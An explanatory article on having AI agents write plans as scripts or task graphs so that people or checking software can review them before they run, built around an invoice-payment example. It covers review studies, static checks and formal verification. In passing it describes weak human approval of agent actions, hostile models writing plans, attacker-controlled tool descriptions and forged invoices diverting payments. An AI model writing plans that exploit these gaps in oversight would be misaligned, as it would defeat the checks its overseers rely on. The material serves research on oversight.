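# Programs and scripts as reviewable plans for AI agents

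## What it means for an agent to plan in code

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email or querying a database. Many agents choose each call only after seeing the result of the last one. Others write out a whole plan before the first call runs, as a script, a graph of steps or a structured list of calls. A program plan is a plan that a machine can execute. Because it exists as text before any of its actions run, a person or checking software can examine it and reject it. Programming-language and security researchers studied how much such an examination can establish long before language models existed.

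A tool call is model output in an agreed format. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai on the blog of the internet company Cloudflare, describes the mechanism. The model produces a special marker that corresponds to no text, then a short message in JSON (a common notation for structured data) with the function's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the function and feeds the result back as further input. The model then continues, perhaps with another call. Someone supervising such an agent can approve or refuse the next call, but may have no later steps to review, because the model hasn't produced them yet.

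### The invoice plan

Suppose a user wants an agent to handle the week's bills. The agent could state its intention in prose:

> I will search your mail for invoices from the last seven days and read the account number and amount off each one. I will pay every invoice under 500 euros and then email you a summary.

Or it could write the same intention as a script, here in a simplified Python:

```
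invoices = mail.search(kind="invoice", since=days_ago(7))
paid = []
for message in invoices:
    bill = model.extract(message, fields=["account", "amount"])
    if bill.amount < 500:
        bank.pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
        paid.append(bill)
mail.send(to=user, subject="Invoices paid", body=summary(paid))
```

The first line fetches the last seven days' invoices from the mail system and stores them in a list. The second creates an empty list for recording payments. The third starts a loop that runs the indented lines below it once for each message. The fourth sends the message to a language model, which returns an account number and an amount. This is a runtime model call, and its result depends on how the model interprets that message. The fifth checks whether the amount is less than 500. The next two lines run only if it is; one pays the bill through the bank, and the other adds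 it to the record. The last line is outside the loop, so it runs once and emails the user a summary of the record.

An agent could do this job without a script by searching the mail, reading the messages itself, and calling the payment function for one invoice at a time, looking at each confirmation before going on to the next. The limit of 500 euros would then be part of the model's instructions, and the model would have to apply it afresh to every invoice. In the script, the limit is a comparison that the interpreter (the software that runs the script) makes the same way every time. A checking program can also do far more with the eight lines of script than with the prose paragraph. Whether a human reviewer spots more in the script is an empirical question.

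### Why agents came to write code

Agent developers turned to code mainly for higher success rates and lower costs. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, an influential early comparison, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CodeAct, a system in which every action is a piece of Python. They tested 17 language models with actions written in Python, JSON and plain text. On single tool calls, where loops and variables offer no advantage, Python matched or beat the other formats for most models. The gap widened on 82 hand-written tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. The best model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of these with Python, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python, 7.7 with text and 7.6 with JSON. The result is usually summarized as up to 20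 percentage points more success with up to 30 percent fewer actions. The open models of the time failed most of the tasks in every format.

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to control flow and data flow. One piece of code can apply the same tools to every item in a list and keep intermediate results in variables, whereas JSON needs a new action for each item. But the CodeAct agent ran each snippet immediately and read the output or error message before writing the next, so it did not produce plans for review.

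The models in that comparison are now very old. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison of code and JSON with 14 newer models on 309 entries from a standard tool-calling benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, by up to 10.6 points. The other three, all older GPT models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, largely because they wrote line breaks in a form that made their scripts fail. The tools were stand-ins that recorded their arguments and contacted no service. When one call depended on the result of another, the model had to work out that result from its own knowledge. The test therefore measures whether models can write correct calls in code, and shows much less about whether they can plan around results they have not seen.

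In 2025, the main argument for having agents plan in code became that it reduces the amount of text a model must process. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives agents a uniform way to connect to tools. Most MCP software loads every tool's description into the model's context, the text it can take in at once, and also passes every result through the model. In November 2025, Anthropic proposed presenting tools as code files, so that an agent reads only the descriptions it needs and moves data between tools inside a script. For example, an agent might be asked to copy a meeting transcript into a customer database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which for a two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens, fragments of text about the size of a word or syllable. A script can instead store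 the transcript in a variable and pass it from one function to the other without sending it through the model. According to Anthropic, loading descriptions on demand cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, a reduction of 98.7 percent.

That figure comes from an example, and average reductions are smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a product built on the same idea that cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297.

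Cloudflare had arrived at the same technique two months earlier under the name Code Mode. Code Mode converts MCP tools into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool, which runs code. Varda and Pai suggest that models do better this way because they have seen real code from millions of open-source projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. In 2026 Cloudflare extended Code Mode to its entire API, which has over 2,500 operations. Carey reports in *Code Mode* that describing these operations as separate tools would take 1.17 million tokens, while the two functions that replace them, one to search the API and one to execute code, take about 1,000. This 99.9 percent saving applies only to tool descriptions and doesn't account for the tokens an agent spends on searching and writing code.

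Measurements from outside these companies show similar results. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three open-weight models on simulated office tools and found that scripts used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens than ordinary MCP calls and clearly improved the success rates of two models. These results come from one author's study of synthetic tools. When Rai removed the notes describing the form of each tool's results, the success rate of the weakest model's scripts fell from 55.5 to 16.0 percent. A model that writes the whole script in advance has to handle results it has never seen, and it does this badly without a description of their form. A reviewer of the script presumably needs the same notes.

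Planning in code also makes an agent less adaptable. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi et al., 2026) compared step-by-step calls with single programs across ten MCP servers. The programs used fewer tokens and far fewer turns at similar quality, but they did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the model had left out a conditional branch. An agent working step by step could sometimes recover from that mistake. The invoice plan likewise has no branch for when the bank refuses a payment.

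The industry posts contain little about reviewing code before it runs. Carey writes that "the code acts as a compact plan", but Cloudflare's server runs it immediately in an isolated environment. Anthropic's proposal lists a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring as the requirements for running agent-written code, but includes no step where someone reads the code first. Rai mentions future work on type-checking the scripts before they run.

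Acting through code is not rare. In *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test of agents in shared office workspaces, code execution made up 87.6 percent of Gemini 3.8's direct tool calls over 180 runs. Those runs all contained simulated attacks, so the share in ordinary use may differ. Patel and colleagues still describe JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed systems.

Even in products that ask a person first, approval has become a weak check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to request approval before running commands or changing files, but Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.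 In August 2026 the company made automatic approval the default on most of its plans, reporting that it matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. Even if that result holds up, it comes from a comparison with people clicking through a stream of separate prompts, so it is a poor guide to what careful review of one complete plan could achieve.

### Plans that exist outside the model

The safety argument for explicit plans has a different origin. In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent that both plans and acts, with plans that stay inside it and may in effect be secret. In his open agency model, generative models propose a range of plans, independent critics help to compare and select them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules,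 while separate monitoring guides revisions. One very capable model could in principle fill all of these roles.

This works only if the plan exists outside the neural network that produced it. Drexler points out that the components that act on a plan must be able to interpret it and adds, with caveats, that humans may be able to as well. He doesn't ask for code, but code meets his condition in a strict form, since an interpreter cannot run what it cannot parse. The condition doesn't guarantee that humans can read the plan, however. Drexler was also thinking of large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and left fast tasks like driving to single agents. The invoice plan is closer to his everyday example, travel booking.

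When the plan is a script, a generator, usually a language model, writes it from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. A reviewer, human or software, compares the script with a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, and accepts or rejects it. An interpreter then runs the accepted script and passes each tool call on to the mail system or the bank. The interpreter must run exactly the text that the reviewer accepted, but in the systems that Felendler and colleagues describe, a failing script sends its error message back to the model, which writes a revised script and runs that. The revision is a new plan, so the approval of the old one doesn't cover it.

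A check is only meaningful if the checker, the interpreter and the tool descriptions are correct. Together these make up the trusted base. Most of the appeal is that the model generating the plan doesn't have to be trusted. If the check is good, any plan that passes has the property being checked, even if a careless or hostile model wrote it. Careful engineering can also keep the interpreter's part of the trusted base manageable. In Varda and Pai's design, the script has no internet access and reaches the outside world only through the functions for its connected tools, while supervising software holds the access keys.

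Tool descriptions are a weak point in the trusted base because a checker has to rely on them for everything about the bank. Felendler and colleagues, who warn that running whole programs gives attackers more ways in than separate tool calls do, count tool descriptions among the inputs that an attacker may control. Honest mistakes can also cause trouble. If `bank.pay` is described as taking euros but the bank treats the amount as pounds, a checker enforcing a 500-euro limit will approve a plan that pays 450 pounds, which is more than 500 euros at recent exchange rates.

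### Checks before and during a run

Each run of the invoice plan leaves a trace, which is the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. If the mailbox holds three invoices, for 80, 310 and 730 euros, the trace contains one search, three extractions, two payments and one email. Next week's trace will be different, but the same eight lines of code will produce it. Those lines cover all 1,024 combinations of paid and unpaid that are possible with ten invoices, even before counting different amounts. Users mostly care about a trace's effects. An effect is anything a program does besides computing a value, so paying a bill is an effect but comparing its amount with 500 is not.

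A static check examines the program without running it. On the invoice plan, it can find that the only call to `bank.pay` runs if `bill.amount < 500` and pays that same amount, so no run can include a single payment of 500 euros or more. A dynamic check monitors the program as it runs. Software wrapped around `bank.pay` could refuse any payment of 500 euros or more without analyzing the script, but it would check each payment only when the script tried to make it, after earlier payments had already gone through.

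A check is sound if it never passes a program that can violate the property it checks for. Running the invoice plan on last week's mail and seeing no payment over the limit is not a sound check, because a plan that never compares payments with the limit would also pass if all of last week's invoices were small.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. Sound checkers usually raise false alarms, meaning they reject programs that would have behaved acceptably. Suppose the specification caps the week's total at 2,000 euros. The script doesn't limit the number of invoices, so a sound static check based only on the script must reject the plan, even for a user who never gets more than three invoices a week.

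A sound check also covers only the property someone wrote down. If the language model misreads a 4,800-euro invoice as 480 euros, the plan underpays the supplier without breaking the rule against payments of 500 euros or more.

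## Whether code is easier to review than prose

Reviewers have to notice requirements that nobody wrote down, often with little time. Programmers tend to assume that reviewers do this better with a script than with a paragraph. The evidence is indirect, because most studies of review have looked at either code or prose rather than comparing the same plan in both forms.

### Reading the invoice plan as code

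In the prose version of the invoice plan, the agent promised to pay every invoice under 500 euros and then email a summary. A user could well expect that summary to list the larger invoices that still need attention. But the script summarizes only the list called `paid`, and it adds an invoice to that list only after payment, so the user never hears about a 730-euro invoice. The prose is consistent with either kind of summary, while the script can produce only one, because the interpreter runs each line the same way regardless of what its author intended.

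In the script, a language model takes the account number from an email, and the next lines pass it directly to `bank.pay`. No line compares it with a list of known suppliers or with the account that the same supplier used last month, so anyone who can get a message into the mailbox that the search counts as an invoice can collect up to 499.99 euros. The script also doesn't add up the payments, so the total has no cap. If a supplier sends an invoice and then a reminder with the same invoice attached, the plan may well pay twice.

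A careful reader could suspect all of this from the paragraph, but couldn't tell whether the agent will check the payee. The paragraph doesn't mention that check, but it also omits many other things a sensible agent might do anyway. If the script omits a check, running the script won't perform it. Knowing this probably helps a reviewer more than any extra precision about the steps that both versions mention.

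Code also has the advantage that the reviewer reads the same text that the interpreter runs. After the user approves a prose plan, a language model has to reread it and choose tool calls, which may differ from what the user pictured. Software can also help the reviewer. A text search finds the script's only call to `bank.pay`, while a search for "pay" in a prose plan will miss "settle" and "take care of".

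### Plans for a competent reader

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes this difference by contrasting two views of how a plan guides action. A plan-as-program is meant for a simple executor that carries out each step mechanically and knows nothing about the subject, so any intelligence has to go into the plan. A plan-as-communication is like directions given to a person, who uses them as one resource among several and keeps reconsidering what to do.

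Their example is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station. The directions were to go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who didn't know the area followed them without difficulty. The directions left out that Essex Street has no sign near that corner, that a fence forces a short detour, and that the walker has to cross another avenue. "First right" also works only if the walker doesn't count a driveway or a parking lot. They managed because they could see the street and knew how streets work.

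A competent reader will also override an instruction. Agre and Chapman videotaped people playing cooperative arcade games, and in one game a player told her partner not to go below an imaginary line on the screen. Eventually everyone went below it. Nobody had withdrawn the instruction, but the players all understood that it no longer applied. This is efficient for two good players, but it would be alarming if an agent treated a spending limit the same way. An agent that reads the invoice plan as communication might make decisions that a reviewer can't find in the plan's text. It might sensibly skip a duplicate invoice that the script would pay, or just as sensibly pay a bill of 505 euros because the user surely wants to keep the electricity on.

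Prose plans can be short because the executor's judgment supplies the rest, and that judgment is what a reviewer would most need to examine.

Agre and Chapman were arguing against the plan-as-program, not writing about review. They objected that constructing such plans involves intractable and even undecidable problems, that the world changes in ways the planner didn't foresee, and that a mechanical executor needs impractical amounts of detail. Their fourth objection was that something still has to connect each symbol in the plan with the right object in the world. Language models have weakened the objection about detail, since they can write long programs quickly. The fourth objection still applies to the invoice plan, where `bill.account` is useful only if it is the supplier's account. The script leaves that connection to a model that has only the field names "account" and "amount" to go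 on, so the program contains a small plan-as-communication.

### What a reader cannot get from the code

Code specifies what to do but usually not why. The invoice script contains the number 500 but nothing about where it came from. If the user meant "500 or less", a reviewer who has only the script can't tell that the comparison is wrong.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on this kind of mistake. Five Python functions each contained one planted bug that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry. One function calculated insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year instead of the actual number of days. Another called for aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and flight cycles had both reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how obscure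 the convention was. With only five functions, these percentages are very coarse. It isn't surprising that reviewers struggled, though, because a function can correctly implement the wrong rule.

Human reviewers often deal with this by asking the author. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, whereas humans also asked about context and the reasons for a design. Humans needed 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion for agent-written code than for human-written code. This could be because agents' code is harder to understand, or just because reviewers use the conversation to steer the agent.

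A script's meaning also depends partly on functions the reviewer doesn't see. The line `mail.search(kind="invoice", since=days_ago(7))` is easy to read, but code inside the mail system decides what counts as an invoice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that AI reviewers have trouble with this too. They gave reviewing agents 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that humans had caught at the time or fixed later, without revealing that there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. An agent using a model from five months earlier did so in 47.7 percent. On 800 changes from one company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines.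 Some agents trusted misleading descriptions and comments, or misjudged how an outside library behaves. The scores count only known bugs, so they don't measure how many false complaints the agents made.

Length can make review harder even when everything relevant is on the page. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted defects. When the file with a mishandled corner case came first, 34 of them found the defect, but only 18 did when it came last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also cites earlier findings that link larger changes with less effective review. The invoice plan has only eight lines, so its length is hardly a problem, but plans for bigger jobs will be longer.

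Reviewers who ask for prose instead of code won't necessarily have less to read, because prose plans can be long too. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects for saved plans that describe a coding agent's intended work. They found 85, written in Markdown (lightly formatted text). The plans averaged 178 lines, and the longest had 901. One project supplied 66 of them, so the average may not be typical.

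### How much reviewers catch

The best controlled evidence on human reviewers comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), an online experiment in which 150 participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed a code change with two security flaws. The code exposed sensitive user data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 participants who got no special instructions, one (3 percent) found the exposed data and seven (21 percent) found the use of MD5. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 46 percent found the exposed data and 61 percent found the use of MD5.

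The share of reviewers who found the password flaw roughly tripled. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. Adding a security checklist made no measurable difference, even when the researchers had tailored it to these flaws. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, so the participants were probably more conscientious than average.

For someone reviewing the invoice plan, "Can this pay an account I have never paid before?" is therefore likely to be a much better question than "Is this all right to run?" But a good question isn't enough. About half of the reviewers who knew they were looking for security flaws still missed the exposed data. Participants who missed the password flaw most often blamed a lack of knowledge. The code named the algorithm, MD5, but reviewers had to know that MD5 was broken to recognize the flaw.

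These flaws resembled honest mistakes, but a hostile author can write code that looks harmless. Professional review does not guarantee that code is safe either. Attackers have exploited audited smart contracts, which are programs that control assets on a blockchain.

In practice, people often don't review agents' code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, written by AI agents and found that 61.4 percent had no review. Of those with a review, 10.1 percent had comments only from humans and 58.8 percent only from AI agents. It is less clear whether people neglect agents' work in particular, because within the same projects, 71 percent of agent-written changes received some review, compared with 65 percent of human-written ones. The two groups differed more in who reviewed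 them. Humans alone reviewed 8 percent of the reviewed agent-written changes and 25 percent of the reviewed human-written ones.

Even a human approval can be hard to interpret afterwards. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology startup who has an agent review agents' work and then re-checks its findings. The engineer once approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a particular problem first. The platform could not record the condition, so it logged two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the codebase without the fix.

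### Explaining code in prose

Many people with invoices to pay can't read Python. A model could explain the script to them in plain language, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested this approach under favorable conditions. Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience judged eight AI-generated data analyses from prose explanations of the code. Virk and Liu checked by hand that each explanation was faithful to the code, warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

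Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars. The AI had tried only 1,000 dollars, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu laid the explanations out as separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the same flaw. When Virk and Liu also listed alternatives to each step, four of nine noticed it. The samples are too small to conclude much about formatting. Participants also noticed wrong statements more readily than missing ones, which is more worrying because the worst faults in the invoice plan are a missing payee check and a missing cap.

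Short prose plans seem useful for finding out what users want. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked clarifying questions and then proposed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, without low-level technical detail. Users could edit the plan before it ran. They preferred this agent to one that started work immediately, and made fewer corrections later, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. The study is decent evidence for asking questions first, but gives little reason to think users can find faults in a plan by reading it.

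Explaining code in prose also creates a new problem, because the user approves the explanation but the interpreter runs the script. A model might describe the invoice script as "paying your suppliers", which suggests that the code checks the payee when it doesn't. Virk and Liu dealt with this problem by hand, but nobody will do that for everyday plans. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several researchers treated the model's explanation of its own code as a form of verification. One said that when they didn't want to read a new version, they usually asked the model, "What did you change in this version?" The study's logs contained several cases where users appeared to miss errors or odd behavior in generated code.

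Ordinary software could produce the explanation by using fixed rules to turn each line of code into a stock sentence. Engineers could check those rules once, and the software would then be part of the trusted base. The explanation would be faithful but nearly as literal as the script, and reviewers would not learn from it that the payee check is missing unless someone had written a rule for that.

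### What prose needs before a machine can check it

Many software projects give coding agents standing instructions in prose, in files such as AGENTS.md, about which conventions to follow and which commands to run. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. They argue that compilers, type checkers and tests can reject faulty code automatically, whereas no comparable tool can check whether a prose rule is true, necessary or safe. That leaves review as the only safeguard, but only 27.6 percent of the changes received a comment that raised a real concern about the instructions.

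Three AI reviewers then examined the full projects and found between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the 1,912 concerns that humans had raised. One of them praised the folder structure described in a file, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

These figures are not directly comparable to the 71.9 percent of bugs that the best AI reviewer found in code. The bug test covers one confirmed defect per change, while the instruction-file test counts every valid human concern. About a third of those concerns were about something missing from the file, and code has no automatic defense against omissions either. Code does have a clear advantage with errors such as misspelled names and arguments of the wrong type, which software can detect without knowing what the user wanted.

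Before a machine can check a prose plan in the same way, someone has to translate it into a form with an exact meaning. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models do this. For each plan, the model wrote a state machine, which is a description of the situations that can arise and the steps that lead from one to another. It represented each relevant fact as a variable that is true or false, and gave every variable a starting value. It then described each action by the conditions it needs and the facts it changes, with a counter to keep the actions in order. The model also had to express the goal in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. In this logic, `F p` means that `p` is true at some point, and `G p` means that it is true at every point. Two statements about the invoice plan could be:

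```
F summary_sent
G (pay -> amount < 500)
```

The first requires the agent to send the summary eventually, and the second requires every payment it makes to be below 500. A program called a model checker then searches the state machine for a sequence of steps that violates either requirement.

Ramani and colleagues tried this on a simplified set of planning problems, where the task was to tell valid plans from invalid ones. With GPT-5 as translator, the verdicts were 95.89 percent accurate, excluding the 6.87 percent of cases in which the checker couldn't process the translation. Counting those cases as failures lowers accuracy to about 89 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, reached 52 percent and produced unusable translations for more than a third of the plans. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid gave 99.59 percent accuracy in a third of the time. Newer models would presumably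 translate better, but problems that a model can nearly always solve unaided are a poor test of whether formal checking helps.

Formal checking is attractive because it produces a proof or a counterexample. But that result applies to the translation, and it holds for the original plan only if the translation is right. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's state machines passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan. Suppose the invoice plan said that the agent would pay invoices under 500 euros "and deal with the rest as usual", and the translator dropped the last clause. The checker would correctly prove that every payment in the state machine is below 500 euros. The agent, working from the prose, might still pay an invoice over that limit because the user paid a similar one, for 730 euros, last month. If the translator instead left out the 500-euro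 condition, the checker would reject a good plan.

If the agent ran the state machine instead of following the paragraph, it would run what the checker examined. But the plan would then be a program again, and the user who approved the paragraph wouldn't have reviewed that program.

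## Task graphs as plans

An agent can also write its plan as a task graph, which is exact but much simpler than a script. The graph consists of steps, also called nodes, and arrows between them. An arrow from one step to another means that the second needs the first one's result. The graph is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that following the arrows never leads back to an earlier step. If two steps each needed the other's result, neither could start.

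For the mailbox with three invoices, A (80 euros), B (310 euros) and C (730 euros), the invoice plan becomes a graph with eight steps.

| Steps | Receives | Produces | Example duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | nothing | messages A, B and C | 2 s |
| Extract A, B, C | one message each | a bill with account and amount | 4 s, 9 s, 4 s |
| Pay A, B, C | the matching bill | a payment record, or nothing if the amount is 500 or more | 1 s each |
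| Email | the results of all three payment steps | a sent summary | 1 s |

An arrow leads from the search to each of the three extractions, from each extraction to its own payment step, and from each payment step to the email.

### What software can compute from the arrows

Kahn's algorithm puts the steps into a valid order. It counts the arrows coming into each step, picks any step whose count is zero, and removes that step along with its outgoing arrows, which lowers the counts of the steps they pointed to. It repeats this until no step has a count of zero. If any steps remain, the graph contains a cycle. The algorithm handles each step and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

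In the invoice graph, the search has to come first and the email last. The six steps in between can run in any order as long as each extraction comes before its own payment, so there are 90 valid orders. A user who approves the graph approves all of them, while the script specifies only one.

Steps can run at the same time if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, so all three extractions can start as soon as the search finishes. The eight steps would take 23 seconds if run one at a time, but running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path. Software finds this path by going through the steps in a valid order and adding each step's duration to the latest finishing time among the steps it depends on. Here the critical path goes through invoice B and takes 13 seconds (2 + 9 + 1 + 1), so speeding up the extraction from invoice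 A wouldn't save any time.

A reviewer will probably care more about how far a bad result can spread. If invoice A is forged, the reviewer can follow the arrows from its extraction to payment A and the email, but not to the other two payments. A bad search result can affect every later task.

If the tool descriptions declare types, software can also find missing and mistyped inputs. An arrow directly from the search to a payment step is an error, because the search outputs email messages and the payment step takes a bill. But sending bill A to both payment A and payment B passes the type check, even though it pays one supplier twice and the other not at all.

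### How agents produce task graphs

Early work on task graphs for language models was mainly about speed. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompiler, in which a model writes a numbered list of tool calls with placeholders for results that don't exist yet. For example, when asked how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, the model lists two searches and a calculation that refers to their results as `$1` and `$2`. Ordinary software runs both searches at once, replaces the placeholders with the results and runs the calculation. In tests with the models of the time, this was up to 3.7 times faster and 6.7 times cheaper than ReAct, a step-by-step method.

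LLMCompiler can also start running the first tasks while the model is still writing the later ones. This made it up to 1.3 times faster, but it means a reviewer can't examine the whole plan before anything runs.

PlanCompiler does check the whole graph first. Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, describes a system for data-processing jobs in which the model can only choose steps from a registry of 25 prewritten ones and fill in their parameters. Each step has declared input and output types, such as a file path, a table or a database connection. Before any code runs, a validator performs seven checks:

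1. Every step exists in the registry.
2. Every arrow connects steps that the plan lists.
3. The output type at the start of each arrow matches the input type at its end.
4. The graph has no cycle.
5. No step is disconnected from the rest.
6. Every step after the first has exactly one incoming arrow.
7. Every required parameter is present.

If the plan passes, ordinary software assembles a Python program from the prewritten steps, and the model plays no further part.

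PlanCompiler succeeded on 278 of 300 tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when those models wrote Python freely. It used a smaller, cheaper model for planning. However, Harikumar designed both the system and the benchmark, and part of the gap comes from naming. Counting tasks required a column called exactly `count`, the name PlanCompiler's counting step always uses, and about 45 percent of GPT-4.1's failures came from calling the column something else. The benchmark also did little to test the checks on the graph's shape, because the test software replaced malformed or incomplete arrows with a simple chain before validation.

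The type check rejected nine of the 22 PlanCompiler plans that failed, mostly because the model had confused a database connection with a file or a table. The other 13 passed all seven checks and ran without an error but produced the wrong output. In these, the model had skipped the counting step and written the count as a database query inside another step's text parameter. The validator checks that this parameter is present but doesn't examine the query.

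Any check of the graph alone has this limitation. In the invoice graph, the 500-euro limit is inside the payment steps, so a graph with a limit of 5,000 euros has the same steps and arrows. Making more of a step's content explicit helps somewhat. In an early version of PlanCompiler, plans could leave out the sort direction, and some jobs that should have sorted in descending order silently sorted in ascending order. Harikumar made the direction a required parameter, so the validator now catches the omission, though it still accepts the wrong direction.

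### Branches and loops

Every step in a plain acyclic graph runs once, so the graph can't express "pay only if the amount is under 500" except by hiding the condition inside a step. It can't express the script's loop either. The graph above has three extraction steps, one for each assumed invoice, but the agent doesn't know how many invoices there are until the search finishes. A planner could include enough copies of the loop's steps for some maximum number of invoices, or put the whole loop inside one step, where a graph checker can't inspect it.

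Many agent frameworks, such as the LangGraph library, therefore use richer graphs. As LangChain's *Graph API* explains, steps in LangGraph read and update a shared record called the state, and a conditional arrow calls a function that chooses the next step based on the state. Arrows can form loops. The invoice plan needs to run one copy of a step for each item in a list whose length becomes known only during the run, and LangGraph's `Send` does this. Developers typically write these graphs in advance, and a language model may then choose among the branches.

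The extra flexibility makes the picture less informative. Once the graph contains a loop, no simple ordering of the steps covers the whole run, and something else has to guarantee that the run ends. LangGraph stops a run after a set number of rounds, 10,007 by default in recent versions. A step can also name its own successor while running. LangGraph then draws that step's arrows from the developer's annotations, so a missing annotation can mean a missing arrow. If arrows have conditions, a checker has to analyze those too before it can prove anything about the graph, much as it would for a script.

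### When the file is only part of the plan

Developers often define agents in configuration files that list a model, its instructions, its tools and a limit on the number of steps. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives these files an exact meaning by translating them into a small typed language based on the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical model of functions. The language has constructs for calling a model, calling a tool, choosing a branch and repeating a step at most *n* times. Liu used a proof assistant to prove that a loop with limit *n* ends after at most *n* rounds, provided that every model call and tool call ends.

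The language also led to a linter, a program that scans files for likely mistakes. Liu ran it on 835 configurations from GitHub, and it reported at least one error in 786 of them, or 94.1 percent. In 483 files it found no tool for ending the agent's loop, and in 282 it found no instructions for the model.

Liu calls 94 percent of the files "structurally incomplete", but the agents may still work because many frameworks supply the missing parts elsewhere, usually in Python code. More than half of the files belonged to one framework, CrewAI, which defines tools in Python. When Liu updated the linter to account for how different frameworks end their loops, the number of files with no visible way to stop fell from 483 to 88.

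Liu first planted 42 faults in ten working configurations. The linter found all of them and raised no false alarms on the originals, but this shows only that it recognizes a missing field. Liu then checked 50 of the reported errors from frameworks other than CrewAI by reading the surrounding code. Only 27 (54 percent) were real, meaning that the field was missing from the code as well. Extending the linter to read the Python code removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96 percent. On a larger sample of 175 findings, precision was 100 percent, although Liu judged the CrewAI findings from general knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each project. None of these tests measured how many faults the linter misses in real files.

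The false alarms also matter for human reviewers, because in nearly half of the hand-checked cases, someone reading only the configuration file would not have seen part of the agent's definition.

### Two payments from one balance

Arrows show only the dependencies that the planner wrote down. The invoice graph has no arrow between payment A and payment B because neither needs the other's result. The software may therefore run them in either order or at the same time, even though both draw on the same bank account.

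Suppose the account holds 350 euros, the bank refuses overdrafts, and the two bills are 80 euros for payment A and 310 euros for payment B. If A goes first, 270 euros remain and the bank refuses B. If B goes first, 40 euros remain and the bank refuses A. The approved graph is the same in both cases, but which supplier gets paid depends on which request arrives first.

Checking the balance inside each payment step doesn't solve the problem. Both steps could read a balance of 350 euros before either has paid, pass their checks, and go ahead. If the bank allows overdrafts, the account ends up overdrawn by 40 euros even though each step did its check correctly.

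An arrow from payment A to payment B fixes this, since B then reads the balance after A has finished. The planner doesn't know the amounts in advance, so it would have to put all three payments in sequence. Running them in the order A, B, C lengthens the run from 13 to 14 seconds. A checker could find the missing arrows if the description of `bank.pay` included the fact that it changes the account balance. It would look for pairs of steps that use the same resource, where at least one step changes it and no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. The arrows still wouldn't stop a direct debit from emptying the account during the run.

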